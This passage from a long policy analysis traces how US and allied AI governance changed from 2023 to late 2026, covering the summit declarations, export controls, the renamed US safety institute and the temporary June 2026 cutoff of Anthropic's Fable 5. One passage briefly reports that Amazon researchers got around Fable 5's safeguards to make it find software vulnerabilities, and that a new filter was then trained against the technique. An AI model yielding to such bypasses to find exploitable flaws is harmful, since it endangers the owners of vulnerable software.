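France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on February 10 and 11, 2025. Its declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, covers much more than its predecessors. Its priorities include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet, according to Reuters. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* also lists avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and strengthening coordination in international governance. The signatories acknowledged the Bletchley and Seoul summits but made no new commitments on frontier models.

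Vice President JD Vance gave the American view on the second day. In Vance's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States would be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
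- AI had to stay free of ideological bias.
- The administration would pursue growth in AI that benefits workers.

Vance criticized the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. But he also called for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI instead of strangling it, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them.

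The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed, Reuters reported. Vance's speech is the best evidence of the reason. As background, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The administration later recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. If it already held this view in February, it would have found it hard to sign a statement with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title, whatever the statement contained about dangerous models.

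Britain also declined to sign, but gave a different reason. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer first told reporters that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The government later said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's stated complaint was therefore that the statement did too little, whereas Vance objected to international efforts he saw as excessive. Skeptics could argue that Britain had reasons to stay close to the new American administration. Soon after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which, as Kraus notes, would no longer work on bias. The public record does not show which motive mattered more.

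Other delegations signed the Paris statement without the United States and Britain. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had unanimously approved it on February 6, five days before Vance spoke. China also signed, as did Australia, a close American ally. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. French President Emmanuel Macron used the argument to promote nuclear power. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) quotes him as saying that France would not "drill, baby, drill" but "plug, baby, plug".

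ThePrint's *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach* reported an early count of 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. HCAMag counted 64 signatories, including the Vatican. The difference probably comes from late additions and from how each outlet treated organizations. About sixty countries and organizations signed the statement even though the United States refused. They gave up little by signing, because the statement did not commit them to any burden that depended on the United States accepting one too.

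### New Delhi

India held the fourth summit over five days in February 2026. It drew some 300,000 visitors and was far larger and more public than Bletchley. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". At least twenty heads of state and government came, but attendees told NBC News that fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy were there than at earlier summits (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026).

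The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes, from workers' skills to energy efficiency, and is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Under most themes, the endorsers only "take note of" a project that others may carry out, such as a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses or a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments promise to work toward "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". The declaration sets no deadlines and no duties that a government could breach.

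Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the American delegation and spoke on February 20. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance had to be local, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that delegates were still waiting for the leaders' statement when he spoke. The United States had endorsed that statement by the next day.

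The two acts can be reconciled, because Kratsios was objecting to bureaucracies and centralized control, and the declaration creates neither. Much of the declaration also suited American policy at the time, including its support for industry-led voluntary measures, open-source applications and rapid adoption. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The text may not have surprised Washington either, since the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a revised draft was circulating among European governments by February 10.

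The United States also had a commercial reason to sign. Kratsios used the speech to promote a program for exporting American AI, new financing for poorer buyers, and a Peace Corps scheme to help them use it. He reminded his Indian hosts that Trump had repealed Biden-era export rules that put India in a "supposed second tier". Signing the host's declaration was an easy courtesy to a large potential customer. In terms of the signaling models, an administration hostile to AI safety would sign such a text as readily as a friendly one, so partners should learn almost nothing from the signature about whether the United States would accept a commitment that required real sacrifices.

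Reports of how many signed differ mainly because of when they appeared and how they counted organizations.

| Date or source | Count | How it is made up |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2026 | 88 | 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency |
| List published with the declaration by an Indian embassy | 89 | The first 88 and Bangladesh |
| February 24, 2026 | 91 | The first 88 and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala |

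The New Delhi declaration initially had 88 backers, 86 countries and two organizations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists the three countries that joined later. Some reports give the new total as 91 countries, but it includes the two organizations, so the number of countries is 89. The United States was not one of the three later additions, so it must have been among the original 88.

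Companies also made pledges at New Delhi. Under one, developers and governments will work together on datasets and benchmarks for testing how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures, though each company can choose its own tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This could help people whose languages current models handle badly. The pledge differs from the one at Seoul, where developers accepted conditions under which they would have to withhold a model.

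Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The summit is expected to cost close to six million francs. Its two priorities are the use of AI for innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development of AI. The second could bring safety back onto the agenda. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his administration will decide what the United States signs there.

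### How the wording on safety changed

The word "safety" appears a dozen times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, eight times in the shorter Seoul leaders' declaration and not at all in the New Delhi one. "Safe" was one of seven adjectives in the main list of priorities at Paris.

| Summit | United States | China | Main wording on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Frontier models could do catastrophic harm, and developers should test them |
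| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not take part | Safety, innovation and inclusivity are linked goals; support for safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | AI should be safe, among other qualities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust; voluntary measures led by industry |

In the first summit declaration, at Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was especially urgent. In the last, at New Delhi, which does not contain the word "risk", they noted instead that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important.

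Word counts are a crude measure, since a vague text full of warnings may do less than a dry one that sets up an inspection. But none of the four texts sets up an inspection, so there is little besides the wording to compare. The United States and China both endorsed only two of the texts. They agreed in the first that frontier AI could be catastrophic, but the second contains no agreement about catastrophe.

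### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike the political declarations made at the summits, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty, so it tests whether the United States will accept legal obligations. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States was among the first to sign when the convention opened in September 2024, although it is not a member of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU.

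Kraus notes that even the Biden administration sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The final text requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities, but lets it address the private sector through other measures of its choice. The negotiators therefore weakened the treaty, partly to suit the United States, before any change of president.

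Biden left office four months after the signing without ratifying the convention. The Trump administration's opposition to global governance makes ratification very unlikely before 2029. Under the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty should avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but only until the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. A president can do that with a letter, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. European governments accepted a weaker text to include the United States, which so far has not become a party.

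### The UN panel and dialogue

American policy changed more sharply at the United Nations. The Biden administration introduced the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members supported, including China. At Seoul in May 2024, the United States and the other signatories welcomed that resolution and the ongoing talks on a Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024, and it led to two institutions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In New Delhi, Kratsios attacked the dialogue by name as one of too many forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

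Both institutions now exist. On the day of Kratsios's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the panel of experts had been formed, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer. The first dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Guterres warned there that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, according to Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026). It is less clear what the dialogue will produce. The title of the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published in September, still included the question of what the UN should do with the forum.

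The American presence that week was thin. The United States sent one Commerce Department official of assistant-secretary rank, and the UN's list of prominent guests included no senior American, although a White House official spoke at a meeting the next day. These details come from a Christian Science Monitor report, as summarized in *国际会议时间变了，"过去迁就美国，现在方便中国"* (留白, 2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha. Linda Bonyo, who founded a Kenyan legal organization, told the Monitor that her group used to hold its online meetings in the afternoon, East African time, so that Americans could attend, but now holds them in the morning to suit China. The change is a concrete example of a partner adjusting to American absence with almost no difficulty, though one person's schedule proves little and Guancha has an obvious interest in the story.

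The United States has kept some ties to international work on AI. The same week, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technical agency for communications, set up a working group on standards for AI agents. The American government had approved the group's creation but had not joined it. An official of the agency hoped the government would join later, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

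The United States is also building its own alternative. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of the Pax Silica group of countries. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments to stop approaching AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". He wanted countries to pursue what he called innovation sovereignty through partnerships among free-market economies. By contrast, The Irish Times's *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

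An American vote against a UN text on AI does not always signal a reversal. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Both the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft, which the full Assembly is due to consider in December, would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, as the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). A Democratic administration might well have opposed a resolution with those sponsors too.

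### Did the American reversal empty the declarations?

A simple account of the summits is that the United States sponsored AI safety until January 2025, then stopped, and the declarations lost their substance. Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the main cause of the change among liberal democracies. The Biden White House had driven much of the earlier cooperation. For example, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on voluntary commitments that companies had first made to the White House. Governments worried about tariffs or military support also had reason not to press Trump on AI. At the June 2025 G7 summit in Canada, which the United States attended, leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety".

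The timing at Paris doesn't fit this account well. France began planning an "action" summit before Trump's election. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the summit's working group on governance, with representatives of 29 states, met for seven months beforehand. It must therefore have started around the middle of 2024. French policy had changed even earlier. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though it had proposed covering such models about eighteen months before. In between, the French developer Mistral raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the rules could kill the company.

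The Paris statement also lacked strong language on frontier safety, even though the United States did not sign it. Drafters may have softened it after the November 2024 election in the hope that the United States would sign, but Britain wanted more on security. The host's preferences explain the text better than American pressure. Some of the shift was already visible at Seoul, while Biden was still president, when "safety" disappeared from the summit's name and became one of three goals in the declaration.

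Bletchley may have been a departure from governments' usual enthusiasm for AI. G7 statements on AI from 2016 to 2022 were mostly about its benefits, with some attention to risks. Governments became alarmed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but by 2025 they had returned to something like their earlier enthusiasm. On this view, the United States moved in the same direction as other rich democracies, but further and more abruptly.

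American influence is more plausible at New Delhi, where the final text closely fits the administration's positions. But it also fits those of the Indian government, which wanted to show what AI could do for development and to make the technology more affordable. No one has published a record of the negotiations showing who removed what. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one. Either most of them had changed their priorities or they did not think a declaration was important enough to oppose Washington or the hosts over, and both explanations are consistent with signing having imposed no burden.

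At Bletchley, the United States promised only to identify risks, develop policies suited to its own circumstances and keep talking. It still has a government body that tests models, under a new name, and it still convenes the network of safety institutes, according to Brookings. An American official could plausibly argue that the country has kept every promise in the Bletchley Declaration while rejecting its spirit. The change at the UN was clearer, because the United States had supported the process that led to the dialogue before it attacked the result, though it had no duty to attend.

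The evidence supports only part of the simple account. In the less than nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, the change of president removed the most powerful sponsor of safety language. This probably sped up a drift that had begun elsewhere, and the promises were too loose for anyone to prove a breach. In the earlier model, the yearly benefit *b* that partners could expect from these declarations was small, so even a high risk of reversal meant only a small absolute loss.

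Some of the technical work has continued without much help from the declarations. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is preparing a second version of the framework under which developers report how they follow the G7 code. A government that loses interest in these activities can leave without stopping the other participants.

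The larger loss may be the agreements that governments never attempted. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, could have been a starting point for stricter agreements. The 1992 climate convention was also general, and states built on it for more than two decades before they reached the Paris Agreement. Nobody can measure the value of a stricter agreement that might have followed Bletchley, but a partner government has to guess at it when deciding how much effort to put into the next vague declaration.

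## American AI rules at home and the chips and models promised to allies

Two domestic policies, Biden's executive order and the new AI Safety Institute, backed the American signature at Bletchley, but neither had its own statute. Allies also depended on Washington for advanced chips and access to models. The rules on these have since changed more often than safety policy, mostly under a single president.

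### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the results of its safety tests. But the order set no standard that a model had to pass, so a developer could report an alarming result and release the model anyway. Accounts of how strict it was therefore differ. Linklaters, a law firm, describes it as imposing testing and reporting requirements on developers, while Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that it imposed minimal binding constraints.

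Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

This reversal was easy to predict. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation", as *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) pointed out a month before the inauguration. A partner who read the platform could have estimated that the order was about as likely to be repealed as the Republicans were to win.

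### The institute and the network

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. It would still test models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it would also assess Chinese systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Allies that had set up their own institutes to work with the American one now had a counterpart instructed to oppose some of their regulations.

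The testing has continued. CAISI's voluntary agreements to examine models before release date back to the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI take part, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to nearly two years of such work with the government, a period that spans both presidencies. Because the testing was always voluntary, it did not depend on any legal duty that ended when Biden's order was revoked. The revocation mainly ended the reporting requirement, which had applied even to developers unwilling to cooperate.

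By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Allies can't make much use of the center's tests if they don't see the results.

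The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. Biden's officials hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, with nine other members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) call the network an excellent starting point and recommend that the United States and Britain share their evaluation results with other countries. The network survived a change of president and still gives partners a channel, though for a narrower purpose than its founders intended.

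### Who may buy the chips

Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts in late 2024 and sorted their views on AI exports into three strategies. The United States could keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies (control), sell them as widely as possible before Chinese suppliers established themselves (diffusion), or use access as a bargaining tool (leverage). Winter-Levy expected both control and diffusion to have supporters in the new administration, and American policy has since moved among all three strategies.

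On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published an export control rule that divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and several EU members such as Poland, faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The same day, the European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others.

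Exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and promised a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day and then offered chips to Gulf states through individual deals.

The withdrawal was good news for second-tier countries. But a company planning a large data center in Warsaw would have seen the number of chips it could buy change twice in four months. An individual deal may allow more chips than the rule did, but it depends more on relations with whoever is president.

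American policy on chip sales to China changed direction within months, under one president. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

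In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their companies' exports of chipmaking machines after Washington pressed them to help slow China's progress. The United States kept its own controls on these machines in 2025, but Washington was now willing to relax the broader strategy for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Japanese and Dutch firms had given up sales for that strategy, so allies had reason to notice the change.

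A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 moved American policy back toward tighter controls. It requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such centers abroad without importing them. The rule also affects the countries that host the centers, because operators there now have to consider whether they will lose their supply of chips if they serve a Chinese customer. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill, so the rules may change again.

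### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Access to models changed fastest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited it to selected customers. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), former Defense Department official Ferren says Mythos produced a "remarkable about-face" in a White House that had until then been deregulating aggressively.

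Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing such models on May 21. He put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The narrower order he signed on June 2 is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in three steps:

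1. The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government may together choose which partners get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and the order adds that nothing in the section creates a mandatory license for releasing a model.

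Anthropic released its next model in two versions on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not specify the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

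The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic repeated the test and found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the department sent a letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which in practice were American organizations. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios'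 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Biden's tier rule would have required licenses for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The June 2 order did not strictly forbid the directive, because its disclaimer of a licensing power covered only its own section. That distinction would not have helped a foreign customer who had read the order as a promise of light regulation.

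Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. With no warning, they were exposed to the extra loss labeled *L* in the earlier model. Ferren argues that this "erratic approach" is undermining the credibility of American AI abroad, and that allies will not build on models that Washington may cut off without warning or coordination. He also partly blames Anthropic, which had apologized the day before the directive for secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy its technology.

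The table marks which of these changes came within one presidency.

| Date | Change | Within one presidency? |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | No |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce withdraws Biden's three-tier chip rule | No |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | No |
| July 2025 | Administration agrees to license H20 sales to China, which it had stopped in April | Yes |
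| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to China, relaxing limits inherited from Biden | No |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump orders voluntary testing before release, after a year of deregulation | Yes |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifts the bar | Yes |
| November 19, 2026 | Licensing rule on remote access tightens controls on computing for China | Yes |

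All the changes listed for 2026 came within one presidency.

### The administration's case

The administration says its goals have stayed the same while the technology has changed. The June 2 order attributes American leadership in AI to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but accepts that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations". Ignoring Mythos for the sake of consistency would have served America's allies badly, since their hospitals and power grids run on the same vulnerable software.

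Officials also defend the June directive by its results. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune that "in just two weeks, we have worked diligently" to keep the American lead while protecting security. Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to approve Fable 5. The administration maintains that selling chips to China keeps developers there dependent on American technology and denies revenue to Chinese competitors such as Huawei. It can also point to the export program that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, which gives partners a role of their own. Scott and Pan describe the program's "national champions" initiative, which would combine leading AI companies from partner countries with American chips and models.

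Changing technology explains the June 2 order well. It explains the directive less well, because Anthropic described the reported bypass as minor and the department gave no written evidence to the contrary. It doesn't explain the policy changes on the H20 at all, since the chip was the same in July 2025 as in April. Those changes look more like a contest between advisers who favored control and advisers who favored diffusion, with each side prevailing in turn. Partners find such reversals hard to forecast because they don't appear in party platforms.

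Secrecy makes forecasting even harder, because allied governments cannot tell whether a promise has changed if they have never seen its terms. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### How far apart the possible futures lie

A partner also has to guess what American law will look like in a few years, and the proposals before Washington in late 2026 had very little in common.

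Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

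Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the definitions would cover models already in use. The bill has not become law, and its introduction does not make it the Democratic Party's position. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

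Democrats take the majority in the new Congress in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, is asking it to set AI safety standards and pay more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Until January 2029, Trump can veto any bill it passes.

Within a few years, American law could leave testing voluntary, give officials a veto over training runs or prohibit the most advanced models outright. Partners cannot be sure which way the law will change next, and they do not all fear the same outcome. A rival worried about American dominance would welcome a ban, but an ally that runs its cyber defenses on American models could lose access to them, as it did in June. Amodei's version might be the easiest to plan around, because only another act of Congress could repeal a statute. Anthropic argued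 similarly when it complied with the June directive, saying that the power to block unsafe models should come from a transparent statutory process. The company would also benefit from rules that bound its competitors equally.

### What allies are doing about it

Allied leaders responded to the June directive within days. On June 14, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. Macron, who was hosting that week's G7 summit in Evian, called the directive "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down (WOKV, 2026, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate*).

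These statements show that the directive damaged trust. It is harder to establish whether it also changed what governments buy and build, because most of the spending began before the directive.

Canada's April 2024 budget set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years for AI computing and already used the word "sovereign", seven months before Trump's election. The European Commission launched InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025 to raise 200 billion euros, including 20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models. The Commission presented this mainly as a way for Europe to compete. Its technology sovereignty package of June 2026 addresses dependence more openly, with draft laws that would reduce reliance on large American technology companies. The Commission published that package before the directive, and Scott and Pan had described allies'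 fear of an American "kill switch" by June 1, so the directive confirmed a worry that was already shaping policy.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, interprets such programs as a move toward independence from the United States and puts their funding at hundreds of billions of dollars. That probably overstates the hedging, because InvestAI's total is a target that includes private investment, and France's PROQCIMA, another of Bitter's examples, is a military quantum computing program that dates from March 2024. Domestic computing centers also give only partial protection. They let a country keep running models it already has, but most of their chips are American-designed, and Washington controls the export of those chips.

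Some buyers are turning to other suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency has decided to replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying advanced American chips under Biden, expanded its ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the developer Zhipu AI, according to Winter-Levy. But Saudi Arabia was responding to being refused, and its choice would have made sense even if American policy had been steady. Carney's plan to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade is more clearly a reaction to American conduct, though tariffs are the larger reason.

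Companies that sell alternatives have a commercial interest in encouraging the trend. On the last day of the G7 summit, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere published an article offering leaders a choice between sovereign AI, from which Cohere would profit, and "digital serfdom" (Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*).

Joint projects without Washington are fewer. The EU and other European countries have pooled money for supercomputers since 2018 through EuroHPC, which chose its first sites for "AI factories" in December 2024. EuroHPC began as industrial policy, long before American AI rules became unpredictable. At Evian, by contrast, the other leaders mainly asked for more American technology. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects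 progress on broadening access to Anthropic's* Mythos. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest, and praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly.

Chatham House notes that the British government pledged to regulate AI but has instead concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning its rules more closely with American ones. In War on the Rocks' *When Trust Becomes Strategy* (2025), Lawrence Pixa, a former American diplomat who advised the British Embassy, describes how American commitments to Britain fared. In 2024 he helped draw up joint research commitments with delivery dates under the Atlantic Declaration, a Biden-era economic partnership with Britain, but they "unraveled within weeks" of Trump's election victory, before he had taken office. Pixa also writes that partners now delay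 ventures and treat American commitments as provisional. He gives no figures for this, but his account of the joint commitments is firsthand.

Most of these programs began with industrial ambitions, and doubts about the United States have strengthened governments' case for funding them. Macron's promise is the best evidence of a direct response to American unreliability, because he offered the money as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation. Most allies still want American models, and Scott and Pan judged in early 2026 that a turn away from American infrastructure remained "more a risk than a reality".

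The risk could outlast the restrictions that caused it. Winter-Levy cites the argument that American export controls on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow and reduced America's market share. The Commerce Department restored Fable 5 in eighteen days, but a government that builds a data center or funds a national developer in response will want to use it for years.

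## Declarations on military AI

Many of the allies that buy American chips and models also rely on American forces for defense. Under Biden, the United States sponsored a political declaration on military AI, endorsed two others and voted for related resolutions at the United Nations. Since Trump's return, it has refused to endorse the latest declaration and voted against the resolutions.

### The American declaration of 2023

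The United States launched its own declaration in February 2023 and collected endorsements for a revised text that November. Endorsers agree that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command, weigh its risks against its benefits, and minimize unintended bias and accidents, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US Military Academy. The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews of new weapons, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training for operators, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left this out.

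None of this is legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance. Support still grew quickly. Forty-seven states had endorsed the declaration by late November 2023, according to the Defense Department news article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By March 2024, 54 had. That month the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to co-chair with the United States. China and Russia were not among the early endorsers, as DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted.

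The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly renounced the declaration, reaffirmed it or reconvened its endorsers. A political declaration has no exit procedure, so a government that loses interest need not say so, and its partners cannot tell whether the commitment still stands. The practical loss to partners is probably small. Canada, for example, can keep testing its systems and training its operators whatever the United States does. It would mainly lose a forum in which the strongest military power discussed its own testing and training.

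### Three summits and three texts

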